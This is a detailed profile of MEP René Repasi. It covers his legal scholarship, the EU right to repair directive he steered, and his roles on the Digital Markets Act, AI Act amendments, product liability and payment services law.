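# René Repasi: from European law professor to leader of the SPD delegation in the European Parliament

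## Legal training, academic work and entry to the European Parliament

René Repasi is a German scholar of European Union law who sits in the European Parliament for the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD). He chairs the SPD delegation, whose members elected him unanimously in March 2024, according to Table.Media's *Repasi heads SPD group, new spokesperson for Manfred Weber* (2024). The delegation belongs to the S&D Group, the Parliament's centre-left political group. The group's page *REPASI René* lists him as its coordinator in the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) and a full member of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON). He is also still a professor of law at Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to his author note in The Parliament, a magazine on EU politics.

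Repasi entered the European Parliament mid-term on 2 February 2022, replacing a colleague who had given up her seat. He came from a university after some fifteen years of academic work, much of it on the rules he would soon help to write.

### How the Parliament makes law

A member's influence over EU law depends heavily on his or her role in handling a given proposal. When the European Commission proposes a law, the proposal goes to the parliamentary committee that covers the subject. The committee appoints a rapporteur, who writes a draft report and presents it to the other members, as electionseuropeennes.eu explains in *The Parliamentary Committees*. They propose amendments and vote, and the report then goes to the plenary, the assembly of all members.

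No political group has a majority of its own, so the rapporteur has to bargain with the others. Each of the other groups appoints a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates the wording on its behalf. Each group also has a coordinator, who speaks for it in the committee and helps decide which group and which member gets each file. A committee's substitute members may take part in its work and even draft reports, but they vote only in place of an absent full member.

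A text that has passed through the Parliament is still only half a law, because the Council, where the ministers of the member states sit, must agree to the same words. Committees therefore also appoint teams to negotiate with the ministers, as the European Parliament notes in its account of their tasks. These talks between Parliament, Council and Commission are the trilogue. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's side, and if the negotiators reach a deal, the plenary and the Council each vote on it. (The Parliament also adopts own-initiative reports, in which it sets out its view with no proposal before it. These bind nobody, though they can push the Commission to act.)

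### From Heidelberg to Rotterdam

Repasi studied law in Heidelberg and Montpellier and passed the two German state examinations in 2006 and 2008. According to his profile at Erasmus University Rotterdam, he spent the clerkship that German lawyers serve before they qualify at the European Commission and at the European Court of Justice, where he worked in the office of Advocate General Juliane Kokott. An Advocate General gives the Court's judges an independent opinion on how to decide a case.

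From 2007 he was a research assistant in Heidelberg, at the chair of Peter-Christian Müller-Graff, a specialist in European economic law. Heidelberg University's *Differentiated Integration*, a portrait from about 2011, describes his project there, which examined how far some EU states could merge their private law, including contract and inheritance law, if others would not join. The researchers solved a case under German law and then French law, and compared the results with those in a third member state whose rules were as different as possible. If all three systems led to the same result, the researchers recommended replacing the separate rules with a common one. If the results differed widely, a smaller group of states could still harmonise their rules.

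Repasi argued for the smaller circle on grounds of legal certainty. If even 20 of the 27 states had the same rules, there would be fewer disputes in which, say, one heir goes to court in the country of origin because its law is more favourable than that of the country of residence. One could object that the same problem would remain between the 20 states and the other seven. Repasi said the idea had nothing to do with the "two-speed" Europe that critics called antisocial, but the portrait gives no argument for this.

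In November 2014 he moved to Erasmus School of Law as scientific coordinator of a research centre on economic and financial governance shared by the universities of Leiden, Delft and Rotterdam. He received his doctorate from Heidelberg in 2016, although Erasmus School of Law, in its 2022 notice of his entry into the Parliament, dated it before the move. He became Professor of Public and Private Interests in January 2021.

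### The scholarly work

Repasi's doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2018, is his most technical work. It examines how the primacy of EU law over conflicting national law operates in private international law, the rules that determine which country's law a court applies to a dispute. The EU has harmonised many of these rules, but others remain national, and primacy is hard to apply to those.

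The Court of Justice's 2008 decision in *Grunkin-Paul* illustrates the problem. A child of German parents was born in Denmark and received a double surname there. German registrars refused to recognise it because the German choice-of-law rule required them to apply the law of the child's nationality, and German law did not allow the double name. The Court found that the refusal infringed the free movement of EU citizens. Neither German rule produces this result alone, since the choice-of-law rule only points to a legal system and the naming rule is harmless as long as a family stays in Germany. A court could set aside the choice-of-law rule and apply Danish law, set aside the naming rule and adapt German law, or recognise the name and leave both rules in place. Primacy as usually stated requires the national rule to yield, but this does not determine which option a court should take. The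 thesis examines how primacy takes effect in this setting.

Repasi's 2017 article on *Ledra* and *Mallis* in the *Common Market Law Review* concerns lawsuits over the rescue of Cyprus. In 2013 the country received a loan from the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that the euro states had created by a treaty outside EU law. As part of the rescue, large depositors in two Cypriot banks took heavy losses, and they sued the Commission and the European Central Bank. Their claims were difficult because of how the rescue was set up. The Commission had negotiated and signed the loan conditions, but on behalf of a fund to which EU law did not directly apply. The Eurogroup, the meeting of euro-area finance ministers, had announced the bank restructuring, but it is an informal body.

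In September 2016 the Court of Justice held in *Mallis* that the depositors could not challenge the Eurogroup's statement, because it was not an act of the Commission or the Central Bank. In *Ledra*, decided the same month, it also refused to annul the loan conditions. But it held that the Commission remains bound by EU fundamental rights when it works for the fund, and that people harmed by a breach can therefore claim damages from the EU. The first claimants to use this route still lost, because the Court considered the interference with their property proportionate. Repasi examined what judicial protection against austerity measures amounts to after these rulings.

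In 2020 Repasi and his Rotterdam colleague Fabian Amtenbrink wrote an article in the *European Law Review* about a dispute between the German Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice. The European Central Bank had been buying large amounts of government bonds since 2015, and German claimants argued that it had exceeded its powers. The German court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which approved the programme in *Weiss* in 2018. In May 2020 the German court refused to follow the ruling. It held that the Court of Justice had reviewed the programme's proportionality so loosely that its judgment did not bind Germany, and that the German central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months. The courts disagreed about who decides where the EU's powers end. Letting the Court of Justice decide makes the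 EU in a sense the judge of its own competence, but letting each national constitutional court decide means EU law can differ between countries and gives a government with a compliant court an excuse to disregard it. Amtenbrink and Repasi called their article a contextual analysis and treated the German decision as part of a longer history rather than an isolated event.

Repasi's own position is plainest in the Brexit report, which the German Green party commissioned on the withdrawal agreement of November 2018. Under the agreement's "backstop", the United Kingdom would have stayed in a customs union with the EU until the two sides found another way to avoid a hard border in Ireland. In return, the UK promised to maintain common environmental and social standards. Repasi argued that the wording left the EU unable to stop a more aggressive British government from undercutting those standards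 while British goods kept their access to the single market. A treaty meant to ensure fair competition, he said in Erasmus School of Law's *To have a level playing field, the EU must set up goals*, "must not just set up the goals but also assign a referee". He thought the EU had let the UK pick the referee from its own team. The House of Commons had already voted the agreement down three times, but his criticism still mattered because both sides wanted to model the rules of their future trade deal on the same text.

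In these last three works Repasi kept asking who can enforce a rule, and against whom. He has taken up a more general version of that question in the Rotterdam chair he has shared with Lieselot Bisschop since 2021. Lawyers traditionally treat public and private interests as different in kind, which Repasi finds hard to maintain when private companies help to define and pursue public goals. In Erasmus School of Law's *Rethinking public and private interests in a changing world* he proposes treating all interests as equal until a formal procedure promotes some of them to public interests, and then asking what special role the law gives them. The EU's emissions trading system is an example. Cutting carbon dioxide is a public interest, but the law pursues it by putting a price on emissions and leaving companies to respond for their own reasons. According to the law school, it is still unclear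 whether laws of this type reach their goals. The proposal gives researchers a place to start, but I think most readers would notice that a procedure can also promote the interest of whoever lobbied hardest.

### Adviser and party politician

Repasi advised the European Parliament as an expert well before he became a member. He covered the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which puts the largest euro-area banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank, and the European Fund for Strategic Investments, an EU guarantee meant to attract private investment. In 2015 he presented *Institutional Aspects of the New Rules on Economic Governance and the Role of the Eurogroup* at a joint hearing of the Parliament's constitutional and economic affairs committees. In 2017 he spoke at a workshop of the Commission's economics department on the *Legal Framework for an EMU Fiscal Capacity*, which concerns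 whether the treaties would allow the euro area its own budget for downturns. He also worked out legal ways to set up a European unemployment benefit scheme for the Commission.

In January 2021 Repasi spoke at a hearing in the German parliament on the EU's new trade agreement with the UK. According to Erasmus School of Law's report, *Repasi considers Brexit deal a 'hard Brexit in sheep's clothing'*, he said the agreement was narrow in scope, fragile, full of open legal terms, and a step back from settling disputes in court towards settling them by strength. The agreement gave the Commission powers to act alone and a seat in a new network of joint committees. Repasi wanted parliaments, especially the European Parliament, to control how the Commission used these powers and its seat. A year later he was a member of the European Parliament.

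Repasi pursued a party career alongside his legal and academic work. He was in the Jusos, the SPD's youth organisation, by the age of sixteen, and became vice-chair of its Baden-Württemberg branch before he left for Montpellier. He traced his interest in politics to a school dispute. As student representative, he wanted to approach the municipal council about a plan to shorten secondary school by a year. His headmaster tried to stop him, so he went to see the mayor as a private citizen, and the council eventually decided against the plan. In 2009 he stood for the European Parliament but did not win a seat. He chaired the SPD's Karlsruhe district from that year until 2016 and also held offices in the state party.

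### Taking over Gebhardt's seat

Repasi owed his seat to a German electoral rule that lets a party name a personal replacement for each candidate on its European list. If an elected candidate later leaves the Parliament, the seat goes to that replacement, or to the next candidate on the list if there is no replacement. Section 24 of the European elections act, published by the Bundeswahlleiterin (the federal returning officer), governs the succession. Under official guidance for the 2019 election in MBl. NRW. (2018), the ministerial gazette of North Rhine-Westphalia, a person can be a replacement only once on a list and must give irrevocable written consent.

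The arrangement matters to the SPD because it runs a single list for the whole country. Without personal replacements, a seat given up by a member from the south-west might pass to somebody from Hamburg. Repasi explained in Erasmus Magazine's *I want to make the distance between Rotterdam and Brussels shorter* that he was paired with Evelyne Gebhardt because the party groups people from the same region and they both came from Baden-Württemberg. Table.Media's *SPD MEP Evelyne Gebhardt resigns mandate* (2021) reported in December that Gebhardt would hand over on 1 February 2022, after 28 years. Repasi took the seat on 2 February and said the chance had surprised him.

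He became a full member of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), where Gebhardt had sat, and a substitute in ECON and JURI. He kept these seats until the 2024 election. The assignments suited a newcomer with two and a half years left in the term, since consumer law, financial regulation and private law were all close to what he had taught.

Repasi told Erasmus Magazine that companies such as Google and Meta tracked Europeans and sold advertising targeted by location or by what people had said, and that he wanted rules giving consumers much more say. He planned to make financial markets his other main field. He also wanted existing laws to be enforced effectively, a concern consistent with the Brexit report.

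Repasi also believed that a law professor could help a parliament by anticipating legal objections and drafting around them. In his view, when members agree on a political goal, the Commission or the Council may end the debate by replying that the idea is very nice but legally impossible. That objection is sometimes real and sometimes a cover for a political one. His argument is plausible, and he had an early chance to test it as rapporteur for the directive on the right to repair.

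### Two jobs

Repasi kept his professorship, telling Erasmus Magazine that he would work for the university one day a week. He described a cycle of two weeks in Brussels, one in Strasbourg and one at home for his Rotterdam work, but admitted that the two jobs often overlapped. Erasmus School of Law's *René Repasi becomes a Member of the European Parliament* (2022) announced that he would work part-time, continue teaching and, for the time being, remain chair of the Faculty Council. The school reappointed him from 1 January 2025.

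He had defended this combination long before he needed to. In the Heidelberg portrait of about 2011, he said that he wanted to decide by his own convictions as a parliamentarian, which "would be more difficult if my livelihood depended on a political office". He had a point, since a member who fears unemployment has a strong reason to please the people who draw up the party list. But the argument fits a full professor on leave better than a professor for one day a week, because a fifth of a salary is not enough to live on. The chair gives Repasi a profession to return to, which is useful, but he still needs the party for his place on the list. The 2024 sample ballot from Kaufering, a Bavarian municipality, lists him sixth for the SPD with "Universitätsprofessor" as his occupation, while several colleagues around him appear simply as members of the Parliament.

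A second employer may, however, want something from a member. Members must declare their outside income and posts so that outsiders can check for conflicts of interest. Transparency International EU (2024), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation, notes that members alone are responsible for what they declare. The newer form also asks for less in one respect. Members need to list side income only above 5,000 euros a year, a threshold that Transparency International EU's *What jobs are MEPs doing on the side* criticises. A professor's pay for one day a week would normally exceed that, so the declaration should include this job.

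Repasi is not unusual in having outside work. In the Parliament elected in 2024, Transparency International EU counted side activities for 74% of members, and paid ones for close to a third. In earlier work, it held that outside jobs are riskier if they pay large sums, if the employer is a registered lobby organisation, or if the job began during the member's term. Repasi took up his chair a year before he entered the Parliament, although the reappointment came later. His pay for one day a week at a university is also unlikely to count as a large sum beside a member's salary of around 100,000 euros.

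The overlap between Repasi's research and his legislative work is probably a harder problem than money. Euronews (2024) raised the same issue about Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat whose outside work touched on fields in which he legislated. Voss replied that he commented only on completed legislation and its interpretation, and that this was no conflict of interest. A law professor could say the same with better reason, since explaining finished laws is the job, but Repasi's chair studies whether a new generation of EU laws achieves its public aims, and he negotiates such laws. He sees the overlap as a benefit because he learns from research where to act and gets research ideas from current policy debates. He may well be right, but he can also end up assessing his own work. Readers of his scholarship cannot learn from a declaration of income which of the laws he helped to write.

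## The right to repair directive

On 18 April 2023, IMCO appointed Repasi rapporteur for a proposed directive on "common rules promoting the repair of goods". A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law, a step called transposition. The EU adopted the directive in little over a year, but most member states missed the deadline for transposing it.

### The proposal and Repasi's report

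Europeans throw away many products that could have been repaired. According to the European Parliament's *New EU rules encouraging consumers to repair devices over replacing them*, this produces 35 million tonnes of waste and 261 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions in the EU every year, and consumers lose about 12 billion euros by replacing goods instead of repairing them. In a Commission study, 77% of EU citizens preferred repairing goods to buying new ones.

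Repasi blamed the law for part of this. Since the 1990s, buyers had been able to choose between repair and replacement if a product was defective within the two-year legal guarantee, but they could claim only from the seller. A seller usually has no spare parts and may be just a website. Repasi explained in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *We want to move to a market where consumers choose to repair* (2023) that sellers therefore tell customers that a new product is easier and comes with a new two-year guarantee, while a repaired one gets only a year.

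The Commission's proposal of March 2023 had two main parts. During the guarantee period, sellers would have to repair a product whenever repair cost no more than replacement, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods*. Manufacturers of some products would also have to offer repairs after the guarantee expired.

Repasi wondered whether the Commission was targeting the right people. Independent repairers had told him that repairs were expensive because of the price of spare parts, not their own labour. He considered giving them a right to the code for 3D-printing parts, so they could make them more cheaply themselves. Manufacturers opposed this, citing safety and intellectual property.

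The Left and the Greens supported his draft in July 2023, but others thought it went too far, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteur René Repasi strengthens proposal for directive* (2023). IMCO nevertheless adopted the report in October by 38 votes to 2. In a statement carried by Tuida News' *Right to repair*, Repasi said the report put independent repairers at the centre, and that if they had technical information and affordable parts, they could compete with manufacturers and lower the cost of repair.

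On 21 November 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 590 votes to 15, with 15 abstentions. The position kept the Commission's priority for repair and added a year to the guarantee for repaired goods. Manufacturers would lend customers a device during a repair, and their duty to repair would cover bicycles. Independent repairers and owners would get access to all parts, information and tools at a reasonable cost, and national repair funds would pay for vouchers. In *Unlocking consumer freedom*, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, praised the text as an improvement on the Commission's proposal.

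### What survived the trilogue

The negotiators had little time because the Parliament's term ended with the June 2024 election. The member states' ambassadors endorsed a compromise on 14 February 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chair of the IMCO Committee of the European Parliament* (2024). The plenary approved it on 23 April by 584 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods*.

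The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024), dropped the priority for repair and let buyers keep their choice between repair and replacement. The seller only has to tell them about that choice and about the extra year of guarantee that comes with a repair. Both the Commission and the Parliament had wanted the priority, so the Council presumably removed it. Consumers therefore keep their existing right to a new product, but the law relies on the extra year of guarantee to persuade them to choose repair.

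The directive includes several of the Parliament's other demands in a weaker form. Manufacturers may lend out a replacement device but don't have to. Each member state must take at least one measure to promote repair, and an information campaign is enough. The list of products includes goods with the type of battery used in e-bikes and e-scooters, but not ordinary bicycles.

The 3D-printing idea also ended in a compromise. Manufacturers may not stop independent repairers from using 3D-printed, second-hand or compatible parts, as long as the parts comply with the rules on product safety and intellectual property, the two grounds on which manufacturers had objected. Repasi got the principle into law, but repairers have no right to the code, so they still have to find a design for any part they want to print.

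### How the finished rules work

The rules on the legal guarantee apply to all consumer goods. For at least two years, the seller is liable for defects that existed at delivery. If the buyer chooses repair, the seller must do it free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience. The repair then extends the guarantee by twelve months, but only once.

After the guarantee ends, the duty to repair falls on the manufacturer and covers far fewer products. It applies only where another EU law sets repairability requirements, such as how easily a product can be taken apart or how long spare parts must remain available. These products include washing machines, dishwashers, fridges, displays, tumble dryers, phones and tablets. Manufacturers must repair them on request, either free or for a reasonable price, unless repair is impossible. They cannot refuse because parts are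 expensive or because somebody else has already worked on the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the duty falls on its authorised representative, or on the importer if there is no representative, or on the distributor if there is no importer either.

Manufacturers that supply spare parts and tools for the listed products must offer them at a reasonable price that does not deter repair. They must also publish indicative prices for typical repairs on a free website. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property.

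Two further tools are meant to help people find and compare repairers. One is the standard European Repair Information Form, which a repairer may give the customer and which states the fault, the price (or a maximum price) and the time needed. The offer stands for 30 days, and if the customer accepts it, the repairer must do the work on those terms. The form is free, but the repairer may charge for diagnosing the fault. The other tool is an online platform for finding repairers, which the European Commission expects to open in January 2028, according to its *Directive on repair of goods*.

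### One washing machine, two breakdowns

Suppose a household buys a washing machine in September 2026, in a country that has transposed the directive and applies its minimum periods. In March 2027 the drum stops turning. Existing sales law presumes that a fault appearing in the first year was there at delivery, so the shop is liable unless it proves otherwise. If the household chooses repair, the shop pays for it, and the guarantee runs until September 2029 instead of September 2028.

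If a machine fails six months after purchase, a repair leaves the household with 30 months of cover, while a replacement with a new two-year guarantee, the offer Repasi described, gives it 24. If the machine fails after 18 months, a repair leaves 18 months of cover and a replacement still gives 24. Where a replacement restarts the guarantee, the 12-month extension for repairs therefore favours repair only if the machine fails in its first year.

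In January 2030, the machine's fourth year, the pump fails. The guarantee has expired even with the extra year, so the shop owes nothing. The manufacturer must repair the machine if asked, but the household will normally have to pay. It can look up the manufacturer's indicative price, find a local repairer on the platform and ask for a form to compare the two options.

Under the directive's recitals, a reasonable repair price may reflect labour, parts, the cost of running the repair facility and a customary margin, but should not intentionally deter consumers. A manufacturer could therefore probably charge 250 euros to repair a machine that costs 400 euros new, or even more, if the price reflected those costs. Many households would then buy a new machine instead.

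### The biggest change in 30 years?

In 2023, Repasi called the proposed right to repair the biggest change in consumer law in 30 years, saying that consumers would now choose repair over replacement. The final law does less to bring that about, because it dropped the priority for repair. It does give consumers a claim against a manufacturer with which they have no contract, which is a real change because they previously had to go to the seller. But the 1999 directive on consumer sales, which also falls within Repasi's 30 years, was probably a bigger change. It gave buyers across the EU the choice between free repair and free replacement, and it covered consumer goods in general, not just the ten product groups in the new law.

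Campaigners have objected to the short list from the start. In November 2023 Right to Repair Europe, a coalition of repair groups, called the restriction to a handful of products "a major missed opportunity". Vacuum cleaners are on the list, and the Parliament used them as an example in its press release, but the ecodesign regulation for vacuum cleaners contains no repairability requirements. Right to Repair Europe (2026) points out that the duty to repair them is therefore meaningless until the EU writes new rules.

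The lawmakers respond that manufacturers can only be expected to repair products that are designed to be repairable. That seems fair, since a duty to repair something that nobody can open would achieve little. The Commission must add new product groups within twelve months after repairability rules for them are published, and it has already added domestic space heaters. But the range of products covered by the right depends on how fast the EU produces ecodesign rules. The campaigners want a single set of repairability requirements for most consumer products, which would avoid this problem, although they admit it will take time.

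Their other main complaint is that the directive never defines a "reasonable" price. The recitals give some guidance on repairs, as the washing machine example shows, but the courts will have to settle what the word means. Repasi also made his biggest promise about price. After the final vote, he said in the European Parliament's *Right to repair* that it would be "easier and cheaper to repair" than to buy new. In September 2026, weeks after the rules were due to apply, Euronews' *Right to repair* (2026) reported that spare parts and repair services were still too expensive for many Europeans. It is too early to blame the directive for that, but the repairers had warned Repasi about this problem in 2023.

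A common worry about such laws is that European firms will bear the cost of repairs while Asian manufacturers sell cheap goods online. Repasi replied that the rules apply to anyone who sells to consumers in the EU, and that no manufacturer would want to ignore the richest market in the world. He also doubted that companies would make a separate low-quality line for other markets, because doing so would cost too much. He is probably right about the big brands, but the rules may be harder to apply to cheap appliances ordered directly from abroad, since there may be no representative, importer or distributor in the EU to carry out the repair.

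Repasi accepted that manufacturers would build the cost of repairs and spare parts into their prices. He thought buyers in a wealthy market should be willing to pay a little extra for the public good. That view is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of savings, at least for people who never have anything repaired.

Member states must also set penalties and allow at least one kind of body, such as a public authority or a consumer organisation, to take violations to court or to the competent authority. Under the ecodesign rules, manufacturers have had to publish repair information for smartphones sold in the EU since June 2025. More than a year later, 80% of smartphones still lacked it, according to *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules, 80% of Smartphones Still Lack Required Repair Information* (Opsomer, 2026). Opsomer is the EU policy spokesperson for iFixit, which sells parts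 and repair tools, so he has an interest in the matter. But if the figure is even roughly right, the ecodesign rules, on which the duty to repair depends, are poorly enforced.

### Transposition

The directive entered into force on 30 July 2024, and member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026. Repasi had not expected many problems with putting it into national law, because it leaves little room for national differences. But the day before the deadline, Right to Repair Europe found that only a handful of states had notified the Commission that they were finished.

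Germany narrowly met the deadline with a law that took effect on 23 July (Pinsent Masons, *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect*, 2026). Ireland's law followed in August (The Irish Times, *Right-to-repair law takes effect in bid to extend lifespan of household goods*, 2026). In the Netherlands, where Repasi teaches, the consumer regulator reviewed the government's bill and said it needed to look further into how repairs would work in practice for consumers (Telecompaper, *Dutch consumer regulator flags issues with implementing EU 'right to repair' law*).

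On 25 September 2026 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it that they had fully transposed the directive. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported that the Commission also sent 18 letters over the extension to heaters. The governments had two months to reply, after which the Commission could issue a formal opinion, the next step. Italy was among the 18 states, according to Eunews' *Diritto alla riparazione, infrazione UE a Italia e altri 17* (2026).

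Under the case law of the Court of Justice, a consumer cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. So until Italy passes its law, an Italian whose fridge fails in its fourth year cannot use the directive to make the manufacturer repair it.

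## Digital markets, artificial intelligence and payment fraud

Repasi led the Parliament's work on the repair directive from the first draft to the final vote, but his role in the EU's digital and financial laws varied more. He was a shadow rapporteur for the Digital Markets Act and is listed as one for the revised product liability directive. Other members led the work on the AI Act, to which he co-signed amendments. He was the rapporteur for the Parliament's annual report on competition policy for 2022, and since 2024 he has been the rapporteur for a payment services regulation that will bind banks across the EU.

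### A late arrival on the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly reach their customers without them. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion euros, and runs a service such as an app store or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

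Under ordinary competition law, the Commission has to prove in each case that a dominant company abused its position, which took almost seven years in the case about Google's shopping service. The Digital Markets Act instead lists companies' duties in advance. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of rivals, combine personal data from different services without consent, or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Services Landmark Rules Adopted* (2022).

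The Parliament had settled most of its demands before Repasi arrived. The rapporteur was Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat. When the plenary debated its position in December 2021, the text already covered web browsers and virtual assistants and provided for scrutiny of "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a promising competitor while it is still small (European Parliament, 2021). Gebhardt had followed the file for the S&D Group. Repasi took it over with her seat, and the negotiators reached a deal seven weeks later, on 24 March 2022.

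A shadow rapporteur who joins at that stage has little scope to add new demands, because the negotiators work from the position the plenary has adopted. He can still influence which demands the Parliament insists on and which it trades away. Some details also stayed open after the deal. The German internet industry association eco reported in its *Highlights from the Past Week* that a version of 27 June added a requirement for gatekeepers to hire a compliance officer, with fines of up to 1% of turnover if they did not.

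Repasi spoke in the final plenary debate on 4 July, and the Parliament approved the law the next day by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement on DSA-DMA digital package*. In the S&D Group's *Stricter rules for big tech and more rights for consumers in digital*, he singled out interoperability between messenger services as an achievement. Someone using Viber would be able to write to a contact on WhatsApp without installing WhatsApp and accepting its privacy terms.

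The duty is weaker than this example suggests. As the Bundestag (2022) explains, the dominant messenger services must let other providers connect to theirs. But a smaller provider has to request the connection first, and Viber doesn't have to do so. A service that attracts users by promising more privacy than WhatsApp may not want the connection. The duty also takes effect in stages, extending to group chats two years after a service comes under the rules and to calls after four.

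Repasi also praised the sanctions. If a gatekeeper kept ignoring its duties, the Commission could forbid it to buy other companies or even break it up, and he expected this to "change the behaviour of gatekeepers". The Commission is a long way from using these powers, since they normally require three findings of non-compliance within eight years.

### Enforcement against American companies

The Commission made its first two findings in April 2025, fining Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million. By then it had opened formal proceedings against three companies, according to *Digital Markets Act enforcement* (Car, 2025). Apple had prevented app developers from freely directing customers to offers outside its App Store. Meta had failed to give people who declined personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram a proper alternative, according to the European law journal eucrim. The Meta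 case concerned a problem Repasi had stressed in 2022, when he complained that websites almost force people to give up their data to continue browsing.

Both fines were well below 1% of the companies' annual turnover, so there is little evidence so far on whether the "painful sanctions" Repasi described would work. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, still called the decisions good news for consumers in *Commission decisions against Apple and Meta necessary to bring more choice* (2025).

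The White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion" and the law a barrier to trade. The technology industry complains more about procedure. The trade association CCIA Europe described enforcement as opaque and discretionary in *Digital Markets Act (DMA) Enforcement Updates 19 March 2025* (2025). Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the law, or at least to give enforcement to an independent agency shielded from political interference.

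Apple has an interest in the matter, but its point about independence deserves an answer. The Commission conducts the EU's trade talks with Washington and also decides whether to fine American companies, so it can be tempted to let one affect the other. An agency without a trade portfolio would avoid this. Washington would also find it harder to put pressure on such an agency, which might not suit Apple. Repasi had made a related argument about Brexit, where he wanted an arbiter who came from neither side.

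At the end of 2025 the European Commission was supervising seven gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, with 23 services between them, according to its own figures. It has since given Google binding instructions to give rival AI services the same access to Android features as Google's own, such as Gemini. The EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and its iPhone operating system, according to the Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*.

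Repasi had a more prominent role in the competition report for 2022, which he drafted as ECON's rapporteur. Parltrack's *50 Plenary speeches of René REPASI* lists two speeches by him in the debate on it. The Parliament uses these annual reports to review how the Commission applies competition law and to press for improvements. But this was an own-initiative report, so the Commission could respond to it without changing its approach.

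### 385 amendments to the AI Act

Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, credits Repasi with 385 amendments to the AI Act in *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He was not one of the law's main architects, although the number makes him look like one. Members of a political group usually table amendments jointly, and Parltrack counts each amendment once for every member who signed it.

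One example is Amendment 310 in JURI, which would have based the whole law on "ethical principles". The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022) lists four signatories, all members of the S&D Group: Ibán García del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques. Because Leitão-Marques signed it, the amendment also appears among 353 amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The Parliament's document is dated 24 March 2022, the day of the deal on the Digital Markets Act. Repasi had been a member for seven weeks, so it is hard to believe that he drafted much of the package himself.

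The European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022) names Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as joint rapporteurs. They had to deal with about 3,300 amendments, by eco's count. Axel Voss drafted JURI's separate opinion.

One amendment Repasi signed would have required anyone who uses an AI system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to inform the people concerned, who could then ask for an explanation. Someone whose loan application a bank rejected based on an AI credit score, for example, could have asked why. The amendment covered AI systems in general, but the final AI Act of 2024 gives a right to an explanation only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

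Another amendment would have required every user of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected. The argument was that a developer cannot foresee every use of a system, while the organisation using it knows whom it will affect. A version of this also became law, but it applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some uses in banking and insurance.

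The most ambitious proposal was a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence with its own staff and an elected chair. It would have advised governments and assessed how well national authorities enforced the rules. People harmed by an AI system could have turned to it if their national authority did nothing or if the system operated in more than one country. The EU instead created an AI Office inside the Commission and a board of member-state representatives.

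Many other members and campaigners wanted something similar to the two ideas that partly survived, so it would be wrong to credit Repasi with them. He also did not lead the Parliament's work on the revision of the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* names the Irish liberal Michael McNamara and the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari as rapporteurs for the part on AI.

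### Liability for defective software

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Compensation for harm from a defective system falls mainly under the revised product liability directive of 2024, whose rapporteurs were Pascal Arimont and Vlad-Marius Botoş. The original directive of 1985 made manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they had not been careless. It was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it covered software.

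The new directive settles this by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a faulty update makes a robot lawnmower ignore its obstacle sensor and injure a child, the manufacturer is liable because it controls the updates, even if the mower was sound when it left the factory.

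The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult if the cause lies somewhere in millions of lines of code. Courts can therefore order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

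The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. Neither the rejected loan applicant nor someone who lost their savings to a fraudster would be compensated under them.

### Who pays for payment fraud

Fraud is the main subject of the payment services regulation, the second law on which Repasi led the Parliament's negotiations. He took it over from Marek Belka, a Polish Social Democrat who was rapporteur until the 2024 election. Repasi already knew the file because he had signed 27 amendments to it. One of them, the European Parliament's *Amendment 91* (2023), which he signed with Belka and Paul Tang, concerns cash withdrawals in shops.

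The law it will replace distinguishes between unauthorised and authorised payments. If a thief steals a customer's login details and transfers money, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund it. If the thief persuades the customer to make the transfer, the payment is authorised and the customer usually bears the loss. Fraudsters have adapted to this with "spoofing", in which they pretend to work for the customer's bank, often with a call or message that appears to come from the bank's own number.

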